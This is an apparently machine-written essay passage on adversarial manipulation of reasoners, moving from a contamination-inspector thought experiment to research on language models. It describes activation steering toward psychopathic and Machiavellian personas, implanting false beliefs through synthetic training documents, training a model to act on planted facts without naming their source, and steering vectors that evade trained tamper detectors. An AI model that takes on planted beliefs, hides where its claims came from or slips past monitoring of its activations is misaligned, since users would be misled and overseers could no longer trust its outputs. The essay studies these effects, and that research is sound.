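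Butzer replies that a speaker who mentions that others disagree immediately gives you a reason to doubt him. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 PM but that other people may tell you it is 4 PM, you should be less sure that it is 2 PM. A law professor can reasonably lead you to disregard what people in a bar think about a Supreme Court decision, but only because you already considered her the better source. But if she says that other constitutional law professors disagree with her, you have a reason to doubt her. Later testimony from one of them may change your mind very little, but only because you should have already taken their disagreement into account.

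The inspector's case supports this. Suppose someone who has seen the laboratory's report tells her only that it is negative. If she believes him, she should lower her probability of contamination from 0.5 to 0.2 immediately, and the report will change nothing when it arrives. To stay at 0.5, she needs a reason to think the laboratory would have reported a negative even if the batch were contaminated.

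In Begby's best example, a hearer has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones, and Smith warns her that Jones will disagree. Butzer thinks the warning should still lower her confidence a little. That seems right if Smith is only predicting what Jones will say. But Smith also tells her that Jones is unreliable, and this claim about a source could properly weaken Jones's testimony. Butzer explicitly sets aside the discrediting of sources, so Butzer's objection doesn't apply to the warning about the laboratory.

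### A new explanation for old readings

A persuader can also change how the inspector interprets evidence she already has. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a persuader who proposes a model of the existing data and offers no new data. A model here is an account of how probable the data were in each state of the world. The audience adopts the proposed model if it fits the data at least as well as their previous model, and they then apply Bayes' rule to the same data.

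The better the old model fits, the less room he has. Let p be the inspector's prior for a claim and F the total probability that her old model gave to the data D. A new model M can make D at most certain if the claim is true, and she adopts M only if M(D) is at least F. So

$$P_M(\text{claim} \mid D) \;\le\; \frac{p}{M(D)} \;\le\; \frac{p}{F}.$$

Suppose she starts with a 0.2 probability that a batch is contaminated and gets one negative reading, which her table gave a probability of 0.68. Her probability of contamination should fall to 0.059, but the persuader can raise it to 0.2/0.68, or 0.29, by claiming that contaminated batches always read negative and that clean ones do so 60% of the time. If she keeps using his figures, a single positive reading from any later batch will make her certain that it is clean.

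More data can make her easier to mislead, because any exact sequence of readings becomes less probable under the correct table as the sequence gets longer. A positive followed by a negative has a probability of only 0.16 under that table, and it leaves her probability of contamination at 0.2. The persuader claims that a contaminated batch always reads positive and then negative, because contamination ruins the second test strip, and that a clean batch never does. Under his story, the readings have a probability of 0.2. Because this is higher than 0.16, she adopts his story and becomes certain that the batch is contaminated.

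An ideal reasoner would resist because she would have given each such story a probability before the readings came in. That probability would be very low, since the persuader could have invented a matching story for any sequence of readings. An inspector who judges models only by how well they fit old data already has a flaw that the persuader can exploit with words alone.

### Manufactured signs of trust

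All these speakers do better if the hearer trusts them. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, explains how manipulators can gain the trust of people who reason fairly well. Porter uses a psychological model in which people decide whom to trust by looking for ability, benevolence and moral integrity, and argues that a manipulator can fake the signs of each.

A speaker can fake ability by giving people something to check. The radio host Alex Jones told his listeners that the US government had used a bomb that turned soldiers gay, and invited them to search for it. Those who searched would find the BBC and the *Guardian* reporting that the US military had looked into such a weapon, though not that it had ever used one. The Flat Earth Society's forum offers a calculation that supposedly proves nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan coast if the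 earth were round, followed by such a photograph. A visitor can check the calculation and even take the picture herself, and she will feel that she has verified the conclusion on her own.

Porter describes manipulators who try to seem benevolent by flattering their audience as unusually intelligent or by claiming to be fighting to protect it. To suggest integrity, they tell emotional stories about sacrifices they have made.

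Signs like these are evidence of honesty only if honest speakers show them more often than manipulators do. Suppose the inspector starts at even odds on whether the speaker who warned her is an informant, and his manner and credentials then impress her. If she thinks slanderers almost never show such signs, she might become 99% sure of him, and the laboratory's negative report would leave her at 0.47. If she knows that half of all slanderers can fake them, she should become at most 67% sure, and the same report would leave her at 0.27.

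### Evidence about a source, or a habit of weighing

Whether the warning about the laboratory changes the inspector's reasoning depends on how she stores it. An ideal reasoner would treat it as ordinary evidence about a source. She would raise her probability that the laboratory is rigged and therefore give the report less weight, but she would not change her update rule.

People can reason like this, at least for a few minutes. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) analysed the judgements of 723 people in a game modelled on a trial. Participants had to judge whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, was above five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks, and who wanted participants to say "longer", might show them a six-inch stick. Other participants met a contestant who wanted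 "shorter" and showed a four-inch stick. About two thirds of the participants had earlier said they expected a contestant to show his strongest stick. Such weak evidence moved their average judgement away from what the contestant wanted, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for the remaining third stayed at 50.

The result suggests that many listeners work out what a speaker would have shown them if he'd had something better. But Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations instead of assigning them at random, and they ran the whole study in one short session. Months later, people may not remember why they distrust a source.

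They might instead keep only a habit of giving the laboratory's reports little weight. The speaker's message would then work as rule manipulation, since it would have changed how they turn evidence into new probabilities. Nguyen's example of a teenager raised in an echo chamber suggests something similar. The teenager seeks out new sources and checks them carefully, but judges them all by beliefs acquired at home. Someone who met the same evidence in a different order would have found the echo chamber's worldview implausible.

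Nguyen takes this to violate the philosopher Thomas Kelly's principle that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. But judging new evidence by one's current beliefs doesn't by itself make order matter. An ideal reasoner who updates by conditionalization judges evidence this way and still reaches the same beliefs whatever the order. If order matters for the teenager, something else has gone wrong, such as forgetting that the distrust of outsiders rests entirely on what the family said.

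We can test which account fits the inspector by discrediting the speaker afterwards. Suppose she was 99% sure he was reliable, and her probability is now 0.47. She then learns that he makes the same accusation against every laboratory. If she stored the warning as evidence, her probability should drop to 0.23, where it would have been without the warning, and she should give the laboratory's future reports nearly full weight. If she stored only a habit of discounting the reports, she will keep doing so.

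Her discount can survive even if her rule hasn't changed, so we should also ask her how likely she thinks it is that the laboratory is rigged. If she still answers 0.84, she has kept the belief but forgotten where it came from, and she may be updating correctly on a bad prior. If she answers 0.05 but treats the next report as she would have at 0.84, her rule is at fault. She might also have since picked up other evidence against the laboratory, so we should compare her with an inspector who received everything she did except the warning.

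Another test is to give her the warning after the report. An ideal reasoner would fall to 0.23 and then go back up to 0.47, the same final figure as before. If the warning instead gave her a habit of discounting the laboratory's future reports, she would stay at 0.23, because the habit would not affect a report she had already weighed.

The dispute about preemption also concerns the order in which evidence arrives. Kelly imagines two equally expert speakers, each ready to preempt the other, and a coin toss that decides which the hearer meets first. If the first could neutralize the second, the coin would determine what the hearer ought to believe. Begby agrees that preemption fails there, but suspects that order may sometimes matter when the evidence is about other evidence. Even then, order can't matter for a reasoner who conditionalizes. Butzer adds that Begby needn't rely on timing, because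 a speaker can just as well say that others "may have told you" something different.

### Facts, exposure and trust

Porter argues that giving people more facts often fails to counter a manipulator they trust. In one of Porter's examples, Beth trusts Jones's programme, InfoWars, and reads there that the organisers of the Grammy awards lied about Taylor Swift breaking records. When the BBC later reports that Swift did break them, Beth takes this as a reason to distrust the BBC, much as someone who trusted the BBC would dismiss a stranger's post on Facebook.

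Tyler Porter, who wrote the paper on manufactured trust, cites a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which some corrections backfired, so that people believed the false claim more strongly. That finding now looks unusual. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported in 2019 that they had tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire. Tyler Porter also cites a 2017 experiment in which corrections reduced belief in Donald Trump's false statements, even among his supporters. The inspector's figures are consistent with this mixed evidence, since a negative report raised her belief in contamination only in a special case, by less than half a percentage point. Fact-checks that achieve little are much more common than fact-checks that do harm.

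Hearing from more sources will help the inspector if she is in a bubble. Negative reports from three unconnected laboratories would lower her probability from 0.5 to 0.015. But if a speaker has made her 84% sure that all three belong to one conspiracy, their reports leave it at 0.48. This is marginally higher than after a single negative report, because a conspiracy would produce unanimous reports. Nguyen notes that conspiracy theories often work this way, by treating independent outsiders as copies of one source.

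Porter's preferred remedy is to undermine the manipulator's credibility. If the inspector learns that the speaker is a slanderer, the same three negatives take her to about 0.10. Porter suggests attacking a manipulator's benevolence or integrity before his ability, since it may be easier to show Beth that Jones doesn't care about his audience than to refute his whole worldview. Even if Beth stops trusting Jones, she will still have to find better sources.

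Discrediting a speaker is the same tactic the speaker used against the laboratory, and a false accusation can mislead the listener just as easily. The accusation also has to come from someone she will listen to. A manipulator who has told her that outsiders will call him a fraud has already weakened their attempts to expose him.

Nguyen recommends repairing trust between members of the echo chamber and people outside it. Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi, became a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college, Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to his Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually abandoned the movement and spent years building a new view of the world. Nguyen describes this as a social epistemic reboot, in which a person suspends all her beliefs and starts again by giving every source the same tentative trust. This resembles Descartes's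 method of doubt, except that the person may rely on others. Nguyen admits it may be more than we can expect of anyone, and that members of an echo chamber seldom see a reason to try it.

A reboot suits someone who can no longer tell which of her beliefs came from the echo chamber. An inspector who remembers exactly what the speaker told her can remove his influence and keep everything else. But if he has changed her update rule, starting again with that rule will not help her.

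Repairing trust will not solve every such problem. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue that bubbles, echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't adequately describe what manipulators do. Public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and official certification, most of which people take on trust. Manipulators exploit the commitments that normally make such claims trustworthy, for instance by leaving out a detail or being deliberately vague.

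Suppose the speaker supports his warning with a genuine auditor's certificate, which cites a genuine inspection of a different laboratory with a similar name. The inspector will be misled even if she hears from every side and trusts auditors exactly as much as they deserve, and so is in neither a bubble nor an echo chamber. The speaker has relied on her not looking up the cited inspection, and has not faked any general sign of good character.

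Moldoveanu and Baum propose ways to audit these chains and to redress breaches of trust. The inspector would audit her chain by checking whether each document supports the next, which she could do without first deciding whether the speaker is honest. However, anyone who checks the documents for her becomes another link in the chain.

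## Experiments that change the input and experiments that change the reasoner

So far we have only supposed that somebody changed the inspector's prior or update rule. Experimenters have to find something real to change, and with people they can rarely do more than control the information. But language models are programs that predict and produce text, and anyone with a copy of one can change the text it receives, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or the training that produced the model.

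### Examples in the prompt and vectors in the activations

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a model's behaviour. One is to put examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model picks up the pattern and continues it, without any change to the model itself.

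The other is activation steering. A model processes text in layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. To steer the model towards a character trait, the experimenters average its activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. They then add a multiple of this difference, called the steering vector, to the model's activations at one layer, without changing the prompt.

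They tried this with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half. The prompt held up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the experimenters measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question. Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model.

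Their equation for the odds $o$ that the model adopts the persona is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of the steering, which is negative if the experimenters steer away from the persona. The other four letters are constants that they estimate from the data. The contributions add up, as they do in the inspector's log-odds. The prior log-odds are b without steering and b + am with it, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. If α were 0, every example would count equally, like the inspector's independent readings. Bigelow and colleagues include α because earlier studies had found that each further example changes a model's predictions by less.

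Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, which are invented values. The model then needs 36 examples to reach a 50% chance of answering in character. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. With 16 examples, adding 2 raises the chance of an in-character answer from 12% to 50%.

The equation predicts an S-shaped curve, because a given step in log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. The measured curves had this shape. As examples accumulated, the model's answers barely changed at first, then shifted quickly towards the persona and levelled off. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away from it moved the curve to the right. Near the crossover, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering could change the model's behaviour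 abruptly.

To test the fit, the experimenters predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out when estimating the constants. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 over the five personas for probabilities and was 0.97 for the number of examples at the crossover. The equation did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the crossover correlation for Qwen was only 0.91. It did less well, at 0.87, on traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

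### What the good fit leaves open

These correlations don't prove that the model reasons by Bayes' rule. Any system that adds up influences for and against an answer and turns the total into a probability will produce S-shaped curves that shift sideways, even if it has nothing like a prior. The experimenters used four adjustable constants to fit a family of smooth curves. They also fitted averages over many prompts, and they compare this with research showing that people's individual judgements can be poor even when the average is close to optimal.

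The discount for later examples raises a further doubt, because an ideal reasoner who considered the examples independent would not discount them. A reasoner who thought they all came from the same source might, but Bigelow and colleagues based the discount on observed behaviour, not on anything the model believes about the examples' source. It is also unclear whether a readiness to answer in character should be called a "belief", since an actor can play a psychopath convincingly without believing that he is one.

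The curves also don't show that steering changes the prior. A fixed piece of evidence worth am would shift them by the same amount, just as swapping one reading and raising the prior gave the inspector the same offset. We can call steering an internal manipulation only because we know the experimenters didn't change the prompt.

The results help distinguish a changed prior from a changed updating rule. If steering had made each example count for more, its effect would have grown with the number of examples. Instead, a formula that adds the effects of steering and the examples fits well. This holds only for moderate steering. Beyond some strength, which varied between personas, the model's answers drifted towards 50% even when the prompt was very long. The examples no longer affected the answers, so steering had damaged the model's updating as well. Steering also had no clear effect on another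 model, phi-4-mini-instruct, and it usually worked in only one or a few layers.

### Magnetic stimulation and bad news

The closest equivalent in people is an experiment that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues published in 2012. In this kind of study, participants estimate their chance of suffering a misfortune such as cancer, learn how common it is, and estimate again. They typically revise their estimates more when the news is better than they expected than when it is worse. The inspector's slanted rule similarly underweighted negative readings.

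Sharot and her colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain. Participants then gave bad news more weight, about as much as they gave good news. Disrupting the matching region on the right did not have this effect. The news was the same throughout, so this looks like rule manipulation.

A drug can apparently have the opposite effect. Shah (2012), in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, describes another experiment by Sharot's group, in which L-DOPA, a drug that boosts the brain's dopamine system, made people more optimistic. The group proposed that the drug weakened their response to bad news. *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, a brain-scan study of depressed and healthy people, found that activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus rose with the size of a participant's error when the news was good. The stimulation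 experiment matters because a scan can't show that the activity caused the change of belief.

Critics have disputed whether the asymmetry exists. Measuring it is difficult because a perfect Bayesian may also revise her estimate more after good news than after bad, depending on her first estimate and how common she thought the misfortune was. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that the critics' methods were flawed. They report that the asymmetry appears for pleasant events as well as for misfortunes, and that people come closer to Bayesian updating when the news is good. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* found that participants revised their estimates more after good news, while simulated Bayesians given the same information revised theirs more after bad news. Both studies support the existence of the asymmetry that Sharot's group set out to remove,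 but neither used magnetic stimulation, so they don't show how reliable the stimulation result is.

*Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief*, a later stimulation experiment, varied both the input, by having participants write about death or something neutral, and the brain region that the experimenters stimulated. Among those who wrote about death, disrupting one region lowered average belief in negative religious ideas to 3.68, compared with 5.05 after stimulation of a comparison region. Among those who wrote about something neutral, there was no significant effect. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (P = 0.241), so the experiment does not establish that the stimulation changed how people responded to thoughts of death.

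### False documents as evidence and as prior

The timing problem arises in practice with training data, which starts as evidence and ends up in the prior. If evidence and the prior really differ, contrary evidence should correct a falsehood less easily when the model learned it in training than when it appears in the prompt.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Believe It or Not*, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims. Some claims were plausible, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Others were absurd to anyone with basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. To implant a claim by training, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that presented it as true, then trained Llama further on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. To implant it by prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive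 prompts and kept the most effective one.

Both methods worked as long as nobody challenged the model. For example, a model that had absorbed the claim that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in three ways. They warned each model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

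Under these challenges, the prompted model often abandoned the claim. The trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the false documents. Having another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering also hardly changed its belief in the false claims it had been trained on.

This is roughly what we should expect if the prompted claim acts like one misleading reading and the training like a shifted prior. But the two methods also differ in how much text they use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the same kind of training, puts the length of a document at about 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At that length, the training used some 20 million tokens for a single false claim, compared with one prompt. A reasoner who had conditionalized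 on 40,000 reports would also be harder to argue with than one who had heard a single report, wherever it stored them. So the experiment shows that implanted beliefs last longer, but it can't show how much of this is due to the method used to implant them.

"Prior" is also a loose description of what the training produced. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An ideal reasoner would assign the law one probability and use that probability in both tasks.

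Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations. Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from training or from the prompt. Stricter probes, designed to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training. A model may still believe a falsehood that a stricter probe detects, because the probe may be responding to an oddity of the artificial documents.

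### Training a model to trust its prompt

Experimenters can also train a model to treat a claim in the prompt differently without first persuading it of that claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. They placed a tag stating the relevant fact before each document, so that the model would learn to take whatever the tag contained as true. They then used the tag for facts the model had never trained on.

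This is rule manipulation. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model gently enough that its belief in a false fact didn't change when there was no tag, but it responded very differently when there was one. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

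They also tested resistance to contrary evidence. A user asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources said the opposite. The model with the altered rule held to the claim in its prompt better than the original model did with the same prompt, but not as well as a model trained on that particular fact.

A second round of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, improved several of these scores. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may have taught the model not to mention the prompt without deepening its belief. They therefore also examined the model's activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared in the original model's activations when it read a false fact in the tag, but hardly at all in those of the trained models.

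### Whether models notice changes to their activations

An ideal reasoner that looks only at a single change in its beliefs can rarely tell learning from tampering. A language model might do better if tampering leaves some other trace in its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on models from Anthropic. Lindsey told each model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, sometimes injected a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked whether the model noticed anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

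Three other studies ran similar tests on models whose activations anyone can inspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for when the ability appears during training. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used models that also take images as input. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect injections.

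| Model | Study | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey, 2026 | about 20% (detected and named) | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026 | about 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished model | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026 | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026 | 63.8% | 7.3% |
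| Gemma 3 27B with a blank image | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026 | 44.7% | 3 in 972 trials |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect injections | Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025 | 95.5% | 0% |

The last column is needed to interpret the 40% in the second row. Before its chat training, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none, so that rate is not evidence that it detected them. The rates for the finished model vary widely because the studies used different prompts and injection strengths. Lindsey's figure comes from the best layer and strength, and his tests predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover it or newer models.

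An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) controls for this in small models with questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Similar checks by Lindsey and by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no such shift in Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemma. Some studies also leave incoherent answers out of their published rates. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) does this, including in settings where as few as 5% of the answers were coherent.

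### Mistaking one kind of change for the other

A model that notices something odd may not know whether the oddity lies in its input or in itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey's main test can't separate the two, because the only unusual trials were those with an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models often reported these as injections, even after instructions explaining the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. That ability would help a defender notice a problem, but it would be little help in working out whether the input or the model needs repairing.

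The opposite mistake occurs too. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a blank grey image and injected the concept of an object. Gemma reported seeing the object in the picture 23% of the time at the strength used for the table, and 51% of the time at double that strength. When the picture showed a different object, Gemma detected only 15% of injections. The model more often mistook stronger tampering for something it had seen, so stronger tampering was not simply easier to notice.

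A model's earlier answers are a borderline case, like the inspector's notebook, because the model wrote them but then reads them back as input. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's context as if it were the model's own answer. When he asked about it, the model said the answer had been an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that answer, the model accepted the answer as intended. An adversary who can alter both the earlier answers and the activations can therefore remove a discrepancy that would have revealed the tampering.

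*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models while they were still writing. Every model gave lower probabilities to the words that followed the change, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned something odd usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user.

Training can make detection much more reliable, as the last row of the table shows. Before that training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected only 7.9% of injections. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their detectors recognised only vectors pointing in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected between 1% and 9% of vectors built for the same purpose by sufficiently different methods, so an adversary who knew about the training could choose one of those methods.

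Detection didn't help the models resist, either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked 150 factual questions while steering the models towards a particular wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave that answer 14% of the time before it learned to detect injections and 40% of the time afterwards, and the other four models they tested also became easier to mislead. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted answer, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest that the signal behind the model's report doesn't feed back into the computation of its answer. A model may therefore report that someone has altered its activations and still give the answer the steering targeted.

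## What a theory of imperfect reasoners would need

A language model that reports tampering and still gives the answer the tampering was meant to produce has one process that detects the change and another that computes the answer. An ideal reasoner can't have this division, because her prior and conditionalization determine everything she believes. The ideal theory can therefore ignore how a reasoner is built, but a theory of imperfect reasoners needs to describe the reasoner as a mechanism with parts that someone could alter separately. The formula u(p, c, e) is a start, but it treats the update rule as a single part, and an adversary may invert the rule for one kit and leave it intact for the others.

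The theory also has to state which parts of the reasoner the adversary can reach and how much he can compute. The troll could push the inspector's beliefs anywhere because nothing limited his search for theorems, and no reasoner is safe from an adversary who can rewrite its whole mind. An ideal reasoner doesn't need either limit. She already knows everything the adversary could work out, and he can't reach her updating rule because she always conditionalizes by definition.

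The theory would need a measure of damage that allows for partial protection. An adversary can exploit both an inspector who squares likelihood ratios and one who raises them to the power 1.01, but the second loses only about ten cents a ticket. A test of whether he can exploit an inspector at all doesn't distinguish the two. That test is enough for an ideal reasoner, because she never expects to lose by looking at free evidence.

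The inspector who assigned zero probability to a stuck device became almost certain of something false. The theory must therefore also explain how to reason about an adversary one can't fully model, a problem that the realizability assumption excludes.

Finally, the inspector needs a rule for how far to trust reasoning that somebody may have altered. She can use Distorted Reflection to correct a belief once she has estimated the chance that she has been drugged, but she makes that estimate with the mind that the drug may have affected. An ideal reasoner is certain that she updates correctly, so she can trust her future self completely.

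### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction builds a limit on computing power into its definition. Every day the reasoner gives a probability to each sentence of a formal language, and that probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A deductive process, such as mathematicians submitting proofs to a database, publishes more theorems over time. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. It is efficient if it can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

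A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits her. *Logical Induction* proves that, for any deductive process, a program can meet this standard.

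That explains why a troll can't make her beliefs swing forever. Suppose his theorems kept pushing the price of a sentence below 40 cents and then above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would make at least 20 cents per swing and never be down by more than 40 cents, so its profits would grow without limit.

The definition also requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices, which amounts to letting traders read prices only with finite precision. Without this restriction, a sentence meaning "my price is below 50 cents" would have no workable price. Traders would make a fortune by buying at any price below 50 cents or selling at any price of 50 cents or more.

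The guarantee doesn't cover traders who need more than polynomial time, and it sets no deadline. A trader may win a million dollars from the reasoner, as long as its winnings have some upper limit. If a market meets the criterion, so does any computable market that differs from it on only finitely many days. An adversary could therefore dictate the inspector's beliefs for a thousand years, and she would still meet the criterion if she then returned to the prices she would otherwise have set. The criterion doesn't limit the harm this kind of prior manipulation does in the meantime.

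It gives less protection against the other two kinds. The criterion scores traders by what the deductive process has published, so if an adversary adds a false statement to the database, the reasoner will come to believe it. If he permanently replaces the program that sets her prices, the theorem no longer applies to her.

### Learning from broken promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a reasoner who faces a series of decisions. In one example, she chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a binary digit of π too remote for anyone to compute. Under ideal decision theory, she should take the digit if it is 1, which she can't know. She can't predict the digit better than a coin flip, so its expected value to her is 0.5 and the sensible choice is 0.6.

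In each round she picks an option and estimates her reward, which lies between 0 and 1. She also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She is a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates don't exceed her rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate infinitely often, she tests its advice, and by the rounds in which she rejects it, the total shortfall of its rewards against its promises has grown without limit.

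Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every round contains an option that guarantees some amount, and such a reasoner can efficiently identify the option and the amount, then in the limit her average reward is at least the average guaranteed amount.

This holds even if the adversary can predict her. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if her program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. No deterministic ideal reasoner can exist here, because knowing her own choice would make the other option look better. The bounded reasoner ends up taking the 0.5 in nearly every round. She doesn't need a model of the adversary, since the second option pays nothing whenever she takes it.

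Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a reasoner with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each round, but none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a shrinking allowance, which for the first on the list could be 1/n in round n. Suppose this hypothesis always bids 0.9 and collects a reward of 0.5 when it wins. It loses 0.4 with each win, and its allowance adds up to only about 14 in the first million rounds, so it can win with that bid about 35 times in those rounds.

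Wealth acts as a prior here, and it provides a measure of damage, which logical induction lacks. An adversary who added 100 to this hypothesis's wealth would cause about 250 more bad rounds before the added wealth ran out. If he instead changed the bookkeeping so that the hypothesis received what it promised rather than what it delivered, its wealth would never run out. Forging the rewards would also work, because the guarantee covers only the rewards the reasoner observes.

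The theory has two other limits. The reasoner must do more computing than the hypotheses she covers, so she may miss a better strategy that takes longer to run. She also considers only the current round. If an adversary offered her a reward of 0.6 today to leave her notebook unlocked, and her other option gave her 0.5, she would learn to take the offer regardless of what he later wrote in the notebook.

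### The adversary who simulates the reasoner

The larger agent in *Paranoia* also relies on prediction, since it simulates a smaller one. Habryka (2025) breaks the attack into steps in *Diagonalization*, a sequel written days later. The adversary has to learn enough about the reasoner to build a model of her, then get predictions from the model, and then find inputs that reliably lead her to do what he wants.

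Habryka recommends three responses, each obstructing one of these steps. Shutting out information leaves the adversary with fewer inputs to choose from, as when a general ignores spies who may be working for the enemy. Courts similarly keep some evidence from juries. Removing deceivers, as the US government tried to do by screening its employees for loyalty in 1947, makes it harder for them to learn how she works. If she becomes unpredictable, the model takes more effort to use.

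The inspector could apply the last of these by choosing at random among ten kits. Suppose the adversary can rig one of them to always read positive. If he knows which kit she will use, he can rig that one, and a positive reading gives her no evidence of contamination. If she chooses at random and he can't foresee her choice, a positive reading has probability 0.82 for a contaminated batch and 0.28 for a clean one, so it multiplies her odds of contamination by about 2.9 instead of 4.

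One commenter objected that erratic behaviour is a bad idea against an adversary who can predict everything, because the erratic act will be the one the adversary wanted. In that case the commenter would prefer a small repertoire and a fixed protocol, since hackers and con artists succeed by getting their targets into unusual situations. Habryka accepted the point. Another commenter suggested that a reasoner often doesn't need to shut out information, because it can use suspect observations for one purpose and keep them from influencing anything else.

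Unnamed, the commenter who took compromised internal processes as the central case, was thinking especially of victims who can't easily tell what the adversary has altered, repair it or remove his influence. Such tampering changes which response is right, because shutting out information prevents most of the damage from a false rule but preserves the damage from a false prior. Suppose the batch is clean and the inspector stops taking readings. If somebody has raised her prior to 0.8, she stays at 0.8, whereas ten honest readings would typically have taken her to about 1,000 to 1 against contamination. If somebody has inverted her rule instead, she stays at 0.2, whereas the same readings would have taken her to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of contamination.

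Removing deceivers can also go wrong if the adversary has altered her judgement of who is deceiving her, because she may dismiss honest sources. She would do better to ask someone whose judgement he hasn't altered. Habryka admits that the model includes only the two opponents, although many good strategies depend on independent auditors and other allies.

### Whether Bayesian theory has room for him

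Commenters on *Paranoia* also disagreed about whether Bayesian theory can handle such adversaries at all. Richard argued that it cannot represent someone who might harm you in ways you can't model. Another replied that Habryka's own first example, the market for lemons, is a perfectly good Bayesian model.

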